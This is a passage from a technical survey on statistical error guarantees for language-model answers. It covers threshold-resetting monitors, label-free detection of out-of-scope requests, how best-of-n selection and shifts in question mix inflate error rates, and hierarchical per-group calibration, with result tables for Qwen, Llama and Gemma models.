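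A monitor that also resets the threshold needs labels for the withheld cases, because a system that has stopped answering otherwise gets no evidence that answering has become safe again. Kotte describes a monitor that keeps, for each threshold on a fixed list, an upper limit on the average error so far among cases that score above that threshold. The system answers at the lowest threshold whose limit is within the target. The limits hold at every step, which requires a wider margin. For 1,000 cases and δ = 10%, with the formula's tuning constant set to 1, the margin is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a Hoeffding limit computed once.

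This monitor never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers, apparently because it abstained on every case. On easier streams it answered between 65% and 97% of cases. However, its limits describe past cases. If a threshold had a record of 10,000 cases without an error and then every case above it went wrong, the average error rate would stay below a 10% target for several hundred more answers.

Kotte also argues that labels from answered cases alone can never support a guarantee under arbitrary shift. His proof uses an adversary that makes the system's first answer wrong. That adversary would also defeat a monitor that sees every label, so the proof shows that no monitor can protect the first answers after a sudden change.

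### Detecting out-of-scope inputs without labels

Some shifts are visible in the inputs themselves, for example when customers ask a shopping assistant for medical advice. *SCOPE: Sequential Conformal Probing for Reliable OOD Rejection in LLM Services*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), watches for such requests without needing to know whether any answer was right. (It is unrelated to the *SCOPE* method for judges in the previous section.) The system works in three steps:

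1. Train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate in-scope requests from a sample of out-of-scope ones, using the layer where the two are easiest to tell apart.
2. Set a rejection threshold by the ranking argument, using in-scope requests only, so that the gate rejects few of them.
3. Bet that the gate is rejecting more than this baseline rate, and raise an alarm when the money reaches a fixed multiple of the first stake.

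The false-alarm bound in step 3 assumes that the true rejection rate for in-scope requests is no higher than the baseline. The ranking argument guarantees this only on average over calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set may be higher. A cautious engineer would therefore use a binomial upper confidence limit on that rate as the baseline.

The table compares the trained classifier with a score that measures how far a request's activations are from those of in-scope requests. "Alarm" is the share of test streams in which the bets reached the alarm level.

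| In-scope requests | New inputs | Classifier: rejected | Alarm | Distance: rejected | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Travel queries | Banking queries | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking query | 39 other kinds | 4% | 1% | 18% | 76% |
| 38 kinds of banking query | The same queries, reworded | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
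| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Both scores detect a clear change of subject. The classifier does no better than chance on closely related banking queries, while the distance score raises alarms but lets 82% of the new queries through. The distance score also rejects every reworded query, although these are valid requests. Neither score bounds the error rate among answers, because in-scope questions can become harder without looking different.

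### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write n solutions and keep the one that the verifier scores highest. This best-of-n selection breaks exchangeability because the calibration solutions were single random draws, while each solution in use was chosen for having the highest of n values of the same score that the gate checks.

Generating more solutions per problem can raise the error rate among accepted solutions, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a model always fails on 20% of problems and always succeeds on the rest. The gate passes 5% of wrong solutions and 60% of right ones, so with one solution per problem, 2% of accepted solutions are wrong. Now suppose the model writes 32 solutions per problem, with independent scores, and only the highest-scoring one is submitted to the gate. On problems the model cannot solve, it has 32 chances to produce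 a wrong solution that scores above the threshold, so the submitted solution passes 81% of the time. On the other problems, it passes almost every time. As a result, 17% of accepted solutions are wrong.

Balaji tested this with two models on new GSM8K problems. He set thresholds using single solutions, then applied them to the highest-scoring of n solutions. The middle columns of the table show the error rate among accepted solutions divided by the target, so a value above 1 means the error rate exceeded the target.

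| Model and score | Target | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 | Coverage after recalibration, n = 1 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 10% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 10% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 16% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |

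For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the error rate among accepted solutions reached about 15% against a target of 10%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only the 3% to 14% of calibration draws that produced a certificate. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all draws, because most draws accepted no solutions.

Calibrating on solutions chosen by the same rule, with the same n, makes the calibration and new cases exchangeable again. The engineer has to generate 32 solutions for each calibration problem but needs to grade only the chosen one. The larger drawback is lower coverage, as the last two columns show. Coverage rose only for Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, where selection brought the error of the chosen solutions down to 12%, below the target before any abstention. For Qwen3-4B, choosing among 32 solutions with the probe was about 3 points less accurate than taking a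 single solution.

### Errors concentrated in one group

The fact-checker from the first section had an overall error rate of 5%, but it was wrong on 2% of everyday claims and 20% of medical ones. A 5% overall limit would have allowed a medical error rate of 30%, because medical claims made up one-sixth of the answers. In general, under an overall limit of α, a group that makes up a share g of the answers can have an error rate as high as α/g. If medical claims grew to half of the answers and neither group's error rate changed, the overall rate would rise to 11%.

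Salem and colleagues found the 47% failure rate by changing the mix of ARC-Challenge questions, which they had divided into easy, medium and hard thirds according to the model's confidence. They calibrated a single threshold on equal shares and tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's overall error exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. (The paper's introduction describes the 47% as a per-group figure, but the results are for overall error.) Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the failure rate to zero. When another model's confidence defined the difficulty levels, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

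No method can limit the error rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data, unless it almost never answers. Suppose a method guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that any claim it answers has at most an α chance of being wrong. Take one claim and imagine a second population, identical to the first except that the system is always wrong on claims nearly the same as this one. If such claims are one in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of containing any, so it almost always looks the same under both populations. The method must abstain on the claim in the second population, so it must nearly always abstain in the first as well. This argument applies to every claim that is rare enough.

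Protecting every possible group above a certain size is hardly easier. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves for prediction sets that a method covering all groups with a population share of at least g can do essentially no better than lower its overall error target from α to α × g.

An engineer can, however, name a few groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, though this requires more labels. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, one fixed threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases. For the limits to hold in all groups at once, five groups need at least 38 cases each, or 190 in total, and 20 groups need 1,020 in total.

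Hierarchical calibration is meant to reduce the coverage lost in small groups. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, for example with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. They divide δ among the groups and set thresholds from the smallest groups upward. They calibrate each larger group only on the questions its subgroups left unanswered, since only those questions will reach it. A new question starts in its smallest group and moves up the tree until it meets a group's threshold. The table gives results on ARC-Challenge with a 10% target.

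| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Error, one threshold | Error, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

With the single threshold at its normal coverage, the worst group's error rate exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials. But tightening the threshold to match the hierarchy's lower coverage protected the groups about as well as the hierarchy did in five of six comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage by itself.

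The guarantee is also weaker than its name suggests. A hard question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold for all questions. The error limit at that threshold is an average over every question that reaches it, so the error rate on the hard ones can exceed the target. The proof also doesn't correct for the search over thresholds, and the version used in the experiments calibrates all levels on the same data, which adds another allowance for error.

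### Wrong labels and dependent cases

Salem and colleagues flipped some calibration labels at random. With 5% of labels flipped, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% it fell to 9%, but the error rate did not rise. Most of the model's answers were right, so most flips marked a right answer as wrong, which made the gate stricter.

A lenient grader makes the measured error rate too low. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong and the grader misses half of the errors, the measured rate on the calibration set is only 5%. The true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the share of accepted answers that are wrong but labelled right. An engineer can have an expert recheck a random sample of the accepted answers, compute an upper limit on that share, and subtract it from the target error rate. If the limit is 2%, a 5% target becomes 3%, which requires 76 error-free cases instead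 of 45.

Ignoring dependence between cases can make the upper limit on the error rate far too low. Suppose 600 accepted claims come from 60 articles, ten from each, and none is wrong. Treating the claims as independent gives a limit of 0.4% with δ = 10%. If claims from the same article are always right or wrong together, there are only 60 independent observations, and the limit is 3.8%. The simplest remedy is to use one case per source, as Balaji did with his math problems. The engineer then needs more articles to tighten her limit, because more claims from the same ones would not help.
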